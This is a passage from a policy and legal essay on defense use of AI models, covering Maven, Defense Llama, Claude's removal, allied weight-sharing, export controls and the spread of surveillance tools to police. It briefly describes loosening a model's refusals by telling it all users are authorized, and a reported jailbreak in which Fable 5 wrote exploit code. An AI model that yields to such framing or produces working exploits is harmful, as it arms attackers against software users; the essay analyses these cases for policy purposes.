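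The integrator therefore has some influence over what the model will do. For example, it might tell the model in its instructions that every user is an authorized military planner, and the model may then answer questions that it would refuse from a stranger. This would make the model more permissive in practice without changing its weights.

An integrator can also add users faster than a developer that signs them up one at a time. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of the military's data analysis systems. People who used the old systems presumably now have access to whichever models Maven runs. Contractors themselves also use the models. Lockheed Martin (2024) built Llama into a tool called LMText Navigator, which processes large amounts of data on the company's own premises.

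Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, went further and changed Llama's weights. On the day Meta announced its exception, Scale introduced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on military doctrine, the law of armed conflict and Pentagon policy. Clegg said Scale's tuned models were for tasks such as planning operations and identifying an adversary's vulnerabilities. Scale offered Defense Llama only on controlled US government systems, through its Donovan software.

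An advertisement showed Defense Llama recommending bombs for destroying a reinforced concrete building with little damage to its surroundings. Weapons experts told The Intercept that the advice was worthless. Scale replied that the example was hypothetical and was only meant to show that a customized model can respond to military questions. The advertisement is poor evidence of how well Defense Llama works, but it shows that Scale was selling a model that would answer questions a civilian chatbot might decline.

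Defense Llama was tuned by a contractor, Scale, rather than by the model's developer, Meta. Meta had made the exception, but Scale decided what the model should learn to answer and had to keep the tuned model secure. Other contractors on Meta's list could make their own versions, and so could any allied government that Meta later added. Under the same arrangement with a closed model, the contractor would hold much more valuable weights.

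### Removing Claude from Maven

In March 2026, during its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon ordered its offices and contractors to stop using Claude within six months. The order was an unplanned test of how quickly the military can withdraw a model from many authorized users.

A Reuters report in Air Force Times described obstacles to replacing Claude. Maven contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Meanwhile, some staff went back to using Microsoft Excel to do by hand the tasks they had used Claude for.

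Many users also did not want to give up Claude. Some put off replacing it because they were still building workflows with it, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping for a settlement. Six months later, an official told the journalist Brandi Vincent that they still paid for Claude at home, where they could get as much done in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems.

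Small contractors seem to have moved faster. Within days of the order, ten defense startups backed by one investor, J2 Ventures, had stopped relying on Claude for defense work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief. They had fewer systems to rebuild and could not afford to lose a military contract. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by September 1, ahead of the Pentagon's deadline, according to a leaked memo reported by the Taiwanese outlet TechNews.

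There are conflicting accounts of Claude's removal from Maven. The BBC found that Claude was still in the system after the phase-out date. But on September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that all the work on Maven had moved to other models "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Michael said about 90 percent of all classified work had moved and that he expected to finish by the end of the month.

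Michael's timetable for Maven is possible but tight. The Pentagon started testing rival models with 25 "power users" in early March and was still testing them in late spring, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The BBC and Michael could both be right if Palantir had switched the main tasks to other models and left Claude installed for the rest. Michael had a reason to make the transition sound smooth, because the Pentagon was defending its treatment of Anthropic in court.

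Even by his figures, a tenth of the classified work still depended on Claude a week after the deadline, despite an order from the Defense Secretary. The delay came from replacing the work that Claude did, which took months. An administrator can delete a model's weights from a server in minutes, and in an emergency the Pentagon could accept the disruption.

The Pentagon also wanted Claude removed, and a recall would be harder if the customer wanted to keep the model. A developer that asked an allied defense ministry to return a model could not give the ministry orders, search its backups or threaten to fire its staff. The developer could refuse to supply the next version, which might persuade the ministry, but the old version would keep working.

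### Different laws

An all-lawful-uses term permits different things under different countries' laws, so a model that suits the Pentagon can be too permissive for an ally with stricter laws. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, but the United States has not. A model tuned on American doctrine might readily help plan a strike with these weapons, and a British officer who followed its advice could commit a crime.

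Limits on surveillance have the opposite problem. Anthropic's contract prohibited mass surveillance of only Americans, so a Canadian or Australian agency could comply with it while monitoring its own citizens. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, evidently wants a broader rule. The Financial Times article *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* quotes him as hoping that allied governments would use the technology to defend Ukraine and Taiwan but not against their own people. Such a rule would have force abroad only if each ally's contract included it.

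Regulators may be unable to help because the EU's AI Act does not cover systems that governments use only for military, defense or national security purposes. In *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, Constantin (2026) concludes that a European developer that refused a military use could rely only on its contract. An American developer supplying a European defense ministry would be in much the same position.

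The main reply is that the closest allies are democracies with their own courts, parliaments and laws, and that many of them have endorsed a US-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Kaplan cites the declaration in arguing for sharing Llama. It is not binding, so it is more a statement of intentions than a safeguard. Still, the differences between American and British law pose a small risk compared with what a hostile state would do with a stolen model, and an ally's own lawyers can review how its forces use a shared model.

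### Vetting and onward sharing

Each country that holds the weights adds people who might leak them. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer with access to Five Eyes intelligence, sold secrets to Russia from 2007 until his arrest in 2012. Herman Simm, who was in charge of protecting NATO secrets at Estonia's defense ministry, passed them to Russia for over a decade.

At the earlier estimate of 15 leaks per million administrators a year, a model that 500 Americans could copy would have about a 3.7 percent chance of leaking at least once in five years. If allied staff leak at the same rate as Americans, adding 500 people in each of the other four Five Eyes states would raise that chance to about 17 percent. Adding only 50 in each would raise it to about 5 percent. On that assumption, how many people in each allied state have access to the weights matters more than whether the state receives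 them at all.

Allies may well protect the models as carefully as the United States does. Snowden and Teixeira were both Americans, and Snowden's files exposed British secrets along with American ones. The worry about vetting is more convincing for the wider circle of recipients. The Five Eyes have decades of experience with one another's clearance systems, whereas a program with members in 15 countries, many of them private companies, has to rely on whatever security requirements the developer sets and checks.

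Recipients might also pass a model on. Under the intelligence agencies' rule of *originator control*, a country that receives a secret may not share it further without the consent of the country that supplied it. The rule works tolerably well for documents, because a copied report is recognizably the same report. A model is harder to track, because an ally could fine-tune it on its own data or distill it into a smaller model, then give the result to a domestic contractor or a third country. The ally would need the originator's consent only if their agreement covered derived models, and the originator might never find out that one existed.

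Supporters of sharing can point out that allied forces fighting together need the same picture of the battlefield, which is part of the case for a NATO version of Maven. If an American model answers a question about a target and the British one refuses, the British officer will probably ask an American colleague to run the query. Britain then gets the answer anyway, but has no record of how the model produced it. This is a good argument for giving allies hosted access on the same terms as American troops. It is a weaker argument for giving them the weights, because a shared picture requires only access to the same system.

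Allies might still insist on getting the weights, because the June cutoff showed how quickly they could lose access to a hosted model. Fortune (2026) described governments scrambling for AI that Washington cannot switch off. But the same article cites an estimate that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, which means few allies could build a model as good as the American ones any time soon.

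Britain is trying to depend less on foreign suppliers. In March 2026 it told its departments to prioritize British AI companies, and it has set up a £500 million unit to invest in them, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. If the policy succeeds, fewer American models will end up on British military networks. The British models that replace them could be just as permissive, since the defense ministry would be the customer and no American developer's policy would apply.

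## Whether export controls and ITAR cover a defense-tuned model

A developer may need a US government license to send a permissive model to an ally, and a contractor may need one to pass such a model on. Two sets of rules could apply. The *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (ITAR), which the State Department enforces, cover weapons and other "defense articles". The *Export Administration Regulations* (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, cover commercial goods that also have military uses. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) traces ITAR to the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 and the EAR to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

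An item under ITAR needs a license or an exemption to go almost anywhere abroad. Under the EAR, the need for a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use, and many goods need none. In neither case does the item have to cross a border. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a *deemed export*, which the law treats like a shipment to that person's home country. (Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.)

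### The questions a lawyer asks

ITAR comes first, because the EAR do not apply to an item that ITAR covers. A lawyer would ask:

1. Does the US Munitions List name the item? The list has 21 categories, such as missiles and military electronics. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), an exporter picks the category that suits the item's general characteristics and then looks for a specific entry.
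2. If the entry covers only things "specially designed" for a purpose, does the item meet that test?
3. Is the item technical data, or would the exporter be providing a defense service?
4. If the answers so far are no, does the item have an export control classification number (ECCN) on Commerce's own list?

Under eCFR's *Specially designed*, software can meet the definition if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the performance the Munitions List controls, or if it is for use in or with a defense article. Several exclusions apply to ordinary products. One covers software with the same function and performance as an unlisted product already in production. Another covers software that its maker developed for general purposes, with no particular weapon in mind.

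*Technical data* means information required to design, build, operate or repair a defense article, and it includes software directly related to one. It excludes general scientific principles and information in the public domain. A *defense service* is help that an American gives a foreign person in making or using a defense article, including military training.

Goods that match no ECCN on the list fall into a catch-all class called EAR99. They can go to most countries without a license, though Cremean notes that Commerce can still block particular recipients and uses. A company that cannot tell which regime applies may ask State for a formal ruling.

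### Three invented models

If a developer trains a general-purpose model to refuse fewer requests from military users and changes nothing else, the model is probably not a munition under ITAR. The Munitions List has no entry for chatbots, and a low refusal rate is not among the performance characteristics it controls. The public version does the same kind of work, so the developer could also argue that the exclusion for equivalent commercial products applies. Soldiers will use the model, but under ITAR the intended use after export is not enough by itself to make something a defense article.

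Claude Gov differs slightly from this case because Anthropic also improved the model's handling of intelligence documents. The nearest entry covers software specially designed for intelligence purposes that uses the electromagnetic spectrum, for example to intercept radio signals. A model that summarizes intercepted messages works on text that other equipment has collected, so it probably falls outside the entry, but the State Department could read the entry more broadly.

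Secrecy could change the answer for both models. The Munitions List has a category for classified articles that no other entry covers. If an agency fine-tuned a model on secret documents and classified the resulting weights, the model would be a defense article even if it refused requests as often as the public version.

If a contractor fine-tunes the model on weapons data from published field manuals and textbooks, the data are in the public domain, and the tuned model is probably still outside ITAR. Defense Llama, which Scale AI tuned on military doctrine, may be an example. But if the data include unpublished design files for a missile and the model can reproduce the important details, the weights arguably contain technical data. Sending the weights abroad would then export those details, and so would letting a foreign user extract them by questioning a hosted model.

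Proving that a model contains controlled technical data could be difficult. A model does not store its training files as readable documents, and it may give a correct figure in one answer and a false one in the next. A cautious contractor would treat any model trained on controlled files as controlled, which is simpler than testing everything it might reveal.

The third invented model is part of a targeting system. It reads sensor reports, matches targets with weapons and sends commands to the guns. Fire control systems are on the Munitions List, so the complete system is a defense article, and software developed specifically for it probably is too. The general-purpose model inside may still qualify for an exclusion if the same weights also run in civilian products. In that case, ITAR would cover the contractor's tuned weights, instructions and connections to the weapon, but not the original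 model.

Whether the rules cover a model therefore depends on its data, function and secrecy, and hardly at all on whether it refuses requests. Refusals matter indirectly, because a model that has been trained on missile repair but refuses to explain it is less useful to a foreign buyer, although the buyer could train the refusals away. It would be odd for the same model to become a munition only because someone had already removed its refusals.

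ITAR can cover a developer's work even if it does not cover the model. An American engineer who helps a foreign army adapt an ordinary commercial model for aiming artillery is probably providing a defense service, because the help concerns the use of a weapon. The work would need State Department approval even if the model could be exported freely.

The State Department can also temporarily place an unlisted article in a miscellaneous category of the munitions list, and its stated policy is to control articles that provide a critical military or intelligence advantage. A very capable model might meet that standard regardless of how often it refuses requests. But if the department declared a leading model a munition, the developer's foreign employees would need authorization to handle the weights, which would disrupt research at laboratories that depend on foreign talent. The disruption would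 be smaller at classified sites, because clearance holders are almost always US citizens.

### The short life of ECCN 4E091

If ITAR does not apply, Commerce's list has no entry that obviously fits a language model's weights. The Biden administration tried to add one in January 2025 with the *AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of certain closed models but excluded models whose weights were public, according to the forum essay *The Open-Weight Paradox*.

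The control depended on how much computation went into training. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A common approximation is C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. If every parameter takes part in every step, a model with a trillion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> ≈ 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup>

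A permissive variant of such a model would also have been above the threshold, because fine-tuning adds to the computation used to train the original. The rule therefore did not distinguish Claude Gov from a commercial Claude of the same size.

Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the rule's three tiers of countries. Developers could not export covered weights to the third tier, which included China. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the first tier could store them, in data centers that met strict standards for digital, physical and personnel security. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were in the first tier, so the rule would have let these companies keep American weights in allied countries.

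Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the rule rescinded, whereas Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, 4E091 currently restricts nothing for exporters.

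The default export controls are weak. Unless Commerce issues a special order, a developer could probably send the weights of a merely lenient model to a British or Japanese company without a license. Commerce could still stop a transfer to a Chinese military intelligence service or to a company on its blacklist. Developers' reluctance to share their most valuable asset is likely to prevent far more exports than the regulations do.

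### The order of June 12, 2026

Commerce showed in June 2026 that it could require a license for an AI model without a list entry. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could receive either. The two share one underlying model but have different safeguards. The letter was an "*is informed*" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a license for a particular export. Commerce had sent such letters to chipmakers, including Nvidia in 2025, but nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

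The trigger was the jailbreak that Amazon's chief executive had reported to the Treasury Secretary. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find flaws in software, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

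Anthropic gave a much milder account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that recalling models on such grounds would halt new releases across the industry. It later reported that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was defending its product, but Amazon or the government could check this last claim by running the same prompts.

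The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The order covered users abroad, foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a Canadian working in Boston also counted as a foreign person. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

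Business customers had the same problem with indirect use. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a foreign employee might unknowingly use a restricted model through a sales tool or an automated agent that sends requests to Anthropic in the background. To obey a nationality rule, a company would have to trace every such connection.

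On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. It also exempted foreign staff at the partners and at Anthropic. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. So for a few days, some users had access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, while no one had access to Fable 5, the safer public version. That makes sense if the government trusted the chosen users more than it trusted the safeguards, which is also the reasoning behind a permissive government variant.

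Commerce withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter while the controls were in place. The filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. Lutnick tied the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

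### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis clearest for the weights, because they are the technology itself and a foreigner who receives a copy has plainly received it. But Anthropic's ordinary users never receive the weights. A control limited to the weights would have affected mainly the company's foreign engineers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the jailbreak.

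It is much harder to call a chat with a hosted model an export. Under the EAR, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review notes that a Fable user sees an answer but never the weights, the architecture or the code. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. Mayer Brown adds that three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of cloud software as outside the agency's rules, and that they were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

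The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory that distills a hosted model does obtain some of the technology. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can work backward from *object code*, the version of a program that a computer runs, to something like the original source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The comparison is persuasive for a person who asks Fable a few questions a day but weaker for a laboratory that sends millions of requests through false accounts. Still, a rule against that practice would not require a ban on every foreigner.

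Commerce could instead treat a model's answers as the export. The EAR define technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using certain items, and a working method for breaking into a computer network might qualify. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that regulators have neglected this issue while debating chips and weights. The theory avoids the problem with "release" because the user receives the answer. But the June letter imposed the license requirement on the models and did not identify which controlled items their answers would help to make.

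This theory would fit a permissive variant better than it fits Fable, because a model that refuses less is more likely to give an answer containing controlled information. It would also be awkward to enforce, because someone would have to judge the answers one at a time or rely on filters like those the developer had loosened for its government customer.

Critics also objected to the scope of the order. One provision that Commerce cited lets it require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that concern about those services had a factual basis, but the order applied to every foreign person in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found that the letter's breadth was unprecedented, although the use of a private letter was familiar.

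Commerce's other source of authority was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Cremean explains that Congress told agencies to consider a technology's development abroad, a control's effect on American development, and its likely success in limiting foreign access. If Kimi could produce the same exploit, a ban on Fable would do little to limit foreign access to that capability. The government could answer that Fable was more dangerous than the one exploit in Amazon's report suggested.

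An exception for published software is another problem for Commerce. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have invoked it because Fable was so widely available. The exception is hard to apply if the relevant technology is the weights, which Anthropic never published. But if every conversation with Fable releases the model's technology, as the government seemed to assume, Anthropic had already released it to the public by opening Fable to anyone who signed up. This argument would not work for Mythos, which only selected organizations could use.

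There is also a serious case for the order. Loveless, an export lawyer, argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export law has always covered intangible technology and that the conservative course is to stop a dangerous transfer first and debate the technical merits later. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible, though he doubts that it covers all remote use. Cremean expects courts to defer to agencies on export decisions. The 2018 act also exempts most of these decisions from the statute that people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies, so a plaintiff has to show something worse than poor reasoning, such as that the agency exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

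On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer that makes legal software and has staff in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. The government has a better argument than its critics about weights, but not about hosted access. For a permissive variant, the law is therefore firmer on the transfer of weights, which can't be reversed, provided that Commerce issues an order before the transfer.

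### Licensing in practice

On June 2, President Trump issued an executive order setting up a "voluntary framework" under which developers could give the government up to 30 days to examine advanced models before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Despite that apparent assurance, Commerce's letter ten days later required Anthropic to get a license to serve most of the world.

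OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and shared the partners' names with officials. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a July report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a general launch, and concludes that the government now decides who may use a new model and when, without explicit authority from Congress.

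The complaint comes from across the political spectrum. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the same of the executive order and treats the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes as confirmation. An earlier Just Security article had predicted that courts would quickly stop any mandatory scheme that lacked a statute. Courts did not do so, because Anthropic negotiated instead of suing and OpenAI agreed to the delay. A developer has little reason to sue over one release if it has to work with the government on the next.

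"Licensing" seems a fair description of a system in which a developer expects punishment for releasing a model without approval, regardless of the term used in the order. The administration can point out that participation is still voluntary on paper, that both companies released their models within weeks, and that some officials feared a real cyber threat. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and two episodes in one month are a small sample.

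The rules of that system are hard to examine because the administration, which reportedly finished the framework in early August, did not publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the questions still unresolved in October included which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

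The second question bears directly on permissive variants. If the framework bars such sharing, it is a stronger check on transfers to allies than either ITAR or the EAR. It would not restrain the Pentagon, because the government both approves releases and is the customer asking for fewer refusals. HSF Kramer describes the overall policy as letting the government use AI freely while placing tighter limits on the most advanced models for everyone abroad.

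### The exemption for Australia and Britain

Section 126.7 of ITAR lets companies and agencies in the AUKUS countries (Australia, Britain and the United States) exchange most defense articles and services without a license. State published this exemption as an interim rule in August 2024. The Federal Register's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) gives its effective date as September 1, 2024. State later adopted the rule with changes, and DLA Piper (2026) reports that the final version took effect on December 30, 2025. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* presents the final rule as part of a wider effort to speed up foreign defense sales.

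eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* limits the exemption to exports, onward transfers and brokering between approved parties. An American company must be registered with the State Department, and a British or Australian one must be an "authorized user" that its own government has helped to vet. The item must stay within the three countries, with limited exceptions, and must not appear on the department's *Excluded Technology List*.

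That list covers technologies that the United States guards even from close allies or that treaties restrict, such as long-range missiles, nuclear weapons and some stealth technology. It follows the categories of the Munitions List, so a model would generally be treated like the system it belongs to. A model built to guide a long-range missile would need a license, as the missile does, while one that helps an artillery headquarters choose targets might not. An older State list, drawn up for defense trade treaties with Britain and Australia, also excludes automatic target recognition for groups of autonomous vehicles. Software of the kind the AUKUS partners tested in their 2023 drone trial could therefore be hard to classify.

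An American contractor that builds a language model into an artillery planning system could send the tuned weights to an authorized British company if the system is not on the excluded list. The British company could then pass them to an authorized Australian one. The State Department would review neither transfer in advance, but the companies would have to keep records, and security rules would still apply to anything classified. Canada has an older, narrower exemption, and New Zealand has none.

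A model that merely refuses less is probably not covered by ITAR, so the ITAR exemption for Australia and Britain would not apply to it. But the Commerce Department removed most of its own license requirements for both countries in 2024, so a permissive model could reach either one with little export paperwork under either regime. The developer and the Pentagon would mainly determine whether it does.

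### What the law can do after a leak

If someone sends a controlled model abroad without a license, prosecutors can seek up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation under either statute. They can often bring simpler charges. The Justice Department prosecuted Peter Williams, who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker, for stealing trade secrets, a charge that does not require deciding whether software is a munition. Leaking a classified model could also violate espionage laws.

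The EAR apply to American technology wherever it is, so a buyer in one foreign country who forwards stolen weights to another may break US law without visiting the United States. The regulations also forbid people to store, use or transfer an item if they know that someone exported it illegally. That gives American cloud companies and websites a strong reason to delete a leaked model, and the Commerce Department can block exports of American chips and software to a foreign company that hosts one. These measures would not remove a copy from a server in Moscow whose owner does not need American goods.

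Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. For a trillion-parameter model, the obvious chokepoints are chips and large data centers, since few people can run such a model at home. Small models have no comparable chokepoint, as the versions of LLaMA that ran on laptops showed.

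Publication may also weaken the legal control. The EAR do not cover most unclassified software that is available to the public without restrictions. It is unclear whether a thief's upload counts as publication, and the government would argue that an illegal release cannot lift the controls it violated. But a prosecutor would find it hard to punish someone for downloading a file that thousands of others have already downloaded and anyone can find with a search engine.

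The government faced this problem in the 1990s, when strong encryption software was on the Munitions List. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread around the world over the internet. Federal investigators closed the case in 1996, after about three years, without charging him or removing the copies people already had. Later that year the government moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's.

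Constitutional law may also limit what the government can do to people who republish weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but proposes building free-speech protections into any licensing system. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only limited ways to regulate open-weight models. The government would have a stronger case against a cleared insider who broke a promise of secrecy than against an outsider who shared the file afterward.

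## How federal surveillance tools reached local police and private buyers

An American company would not need an export license to sell a permissive model to an American city, state or police department. Surveillance equipment has already spread from the military and federal agencies to local police, and court cases and public records show in some detail how it happened.

### Cell-site simulators

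A *cell-site simulator*, often called a StingRay after a model made by the Harris Corporation, imitates a mobile phone tower. Phones within range connect to it and reveal their unique identifying numbers. In *Written Testimony of Jonathan Mayer*, Mayer (2018) told Congress that police use the devices either to track a suspect's phone or to identify every phone nearby, usually within about a thousand feet. Both uses also collect data from bystanders' phones. On the oldest networks still running in 2018, phones did not check whether a tower was genuine, so a simulator could also intercept calls and messages. Phones on newer networks do check, but an attacker can sometimes force a phone back onto an old network.

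The military and federal agencies such as the FBI had used Harris's equipment for years before the Miami-Dade police got it, according to Miami New Times' *Surveillance Nation*. The American Civil Liberties Union obtained purchase records from Florida police, and its *Florida Stingray FOIA* lists a November 2006 memo from Harris to the Miami police about buying a related model, the KingFish. Police in Baltimore were using the technology by 2007, and police in Anaheim, California, were using it by 2008.

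The simulators sold to police cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and federal counterterrorism grants often helped pay for them. Anaheim used money from the Urban Areas Security Initiative, a Homeland Security program, and in return had to use its device for the whole county. Nathan Wessler, an ACLU lawyer quoted in Truthdig's *Data-Grabbing ‘Stingrays’ Are Attacking Our Civil Liberties*, said that the Department of Homeland Security did not check how police used the devices afterward. Anaheim's police chief later listed uses that were serious but mostly did not involve terrorism, including cases of missing people, kidnapping and serial rape. In Tallahassee, police used a StingRay to find a marijuana dealer who had robbed someone with a BB gun, according to KSL's *FBI lets suspects go to protect 'Stingray' secrets*.

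Some departments borrowed a cell-site simulator before or instead of buying one. Florida's state police agency lends its devices to local forces. In November 2019 an outside agency used its simulator several times for the police of Vallejo, California, and four months later the city council approved $766,018 for Vallejo to buy its own. The Center for Human Rights and Privacy (2020) thinks the loan prompted the purchase.

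The House Oversight Committee's *Bipartisan Committee Staff Report* (2016) counted 310 cell-site simulators at the Justice Department and 124 at Homeland Security. The two departments had spent more than $95 million on the technology in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. By November 2018, the ACLU's *Stingray Tracking Devices* had identified 75 state and local agencies that owned simulators, in 27 states and the District of Columbia, and warned that secrecy made this a serious undercount. The known owners were less than half a percent of the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States, but they included the police of New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston. Departments that owned no simulators also got access to the technology through loans.

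### The FBI's secrecy agreements

The Federal Communications Commission let manufacturers sell cell-site simulators only to law enforcement agencies that had signed a non-disclosure agreement with the FBI. The FBI therefore knew about each purchase in advance and could have set conditions on how police used the device. The agreement asked for trained operators but was mainly about secrecy.

A lawsuit by the New York Civil Liberties Union eventually forced the release of a full copy. MuckRock's *Full disclosure at last* reports that police needed the FBI's written approval to describe the technology in a warrant application or in court. They could present their findings, such as a suspect's presence in a building, without explaining how they got them. The FBI could also ask that a case be dismissed to protect the equipment.

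Baltimore police followed these terms even when courts demanded evidence. *Baltimore police often surveil cellphones amid U.S. secrecy* (Gillum and Linderman, 2015) describes a detective who testified that his department had used simulators about 4,300 times since 2007. He said the agreement instructed him to withhold evidence even under a court order, and he had ignored a subpoena the day before. In an earlier case, another detective cited the agreement when he refused to answer questions. "You don't have a nondisclosure agreement with the court," Judge Barry Williams told him. The prosecutors withdrew the evidence rather than let him answer.

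The FBI justified the secrecy by saying that suspects who knew what the equipment could do would find ways to avoid it. That is a reasonable concern about technical details, but most of the blacked-out text in the agreement was about keeping information from courts and the public, according to the Center for Human Rights and Privacy, which compared censored and uncensored copies. Prosecutors also lost evidence because of the secrecy. In 2016 a Baltimore judge threw out key evidence in a murder case because police had used a simulator without a warrant and concealed it, according to The Intercept's *FBI Chooses Secrecy Over Locking Up Criminals* (2016).

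Warrant rules came late because judges had not heard of the devices. The Justice Department adopted a policy of getting warrants in September 2015, almost nine years after the Harris memo to Miami, and Homeland Security followed in October. California's law requiring a warrant took effect in January 2016, and a Maryland appeals court ruled similarly that year. By mid-2018, according to Mayer, every recent court decision had held that using a simulator is a search that ordinarily requires a warrant.

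But the federal policies did not bind local police. In December 2016 the House committee found that many departments still relied on a weaker court order that only required them to show that the information was relevant. EPIC's *DHS OIG Report* (2023) describes an inspector general's finding that two federal agencies, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), had sometimes used simulators without the required court order. House members were still proposing a national statute in July 2025, when they introduced the *Cell-Site Simulator Warrant Act of 2025*.

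Mayer also argued that state and local police committed a crime whenever they switched on a simulator. The device broadcasts on phone companies' frequencies, and the law exempts only federal agencies from needing a license. He knew of no prosecution for operating one.

The local version may have been weaker than the federal one. In letters, the FBI permitted Harris to sell a "state-and-local version of the Stingray product with the restricted software". The published extracts do not describe the restriction. Several police models had the hardware to intercept calls, according to Mayer, but no manufacturer had acknowledged enabling it. If the software blocked interception, Harris sold local police a limited tool and reserved the full version for federal customers. An AI developer could do the same by selling police a model that refuses more requests than the military's version and fewer than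 the public's.

Harris eventually left the local market and stopped supporting its older devices in mid-2020, which Anaheim's staff said would make the city's simulator obsolete. Anaheim spent $755,000 on a Nyxcell device, and Miami-Dade also replaced its StingRay with a Nyxcell model, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office*. Because other suppliers took Harris's place, its withdrawal had little lasting effect on police who already depended on the technology.

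### Aerial surveillance from Iraq to Baltimore

A private company brought wide-area aerial surveillance from a war to an American city. Engineers at the Air Force Research Laboratory and Los Alamos National Laboratory did most of the work on Angel Fire, an airborne camera system that recorded a large area. After a bomb exploded, analysts could replay the images to see where it had come from. Zachary (2009) reports in *Angel Fire surveillance a key tactical asset* that one unit flew more than 600 missions with it in Iraq in seven months of 2008. Commanders also used it to watch protests.

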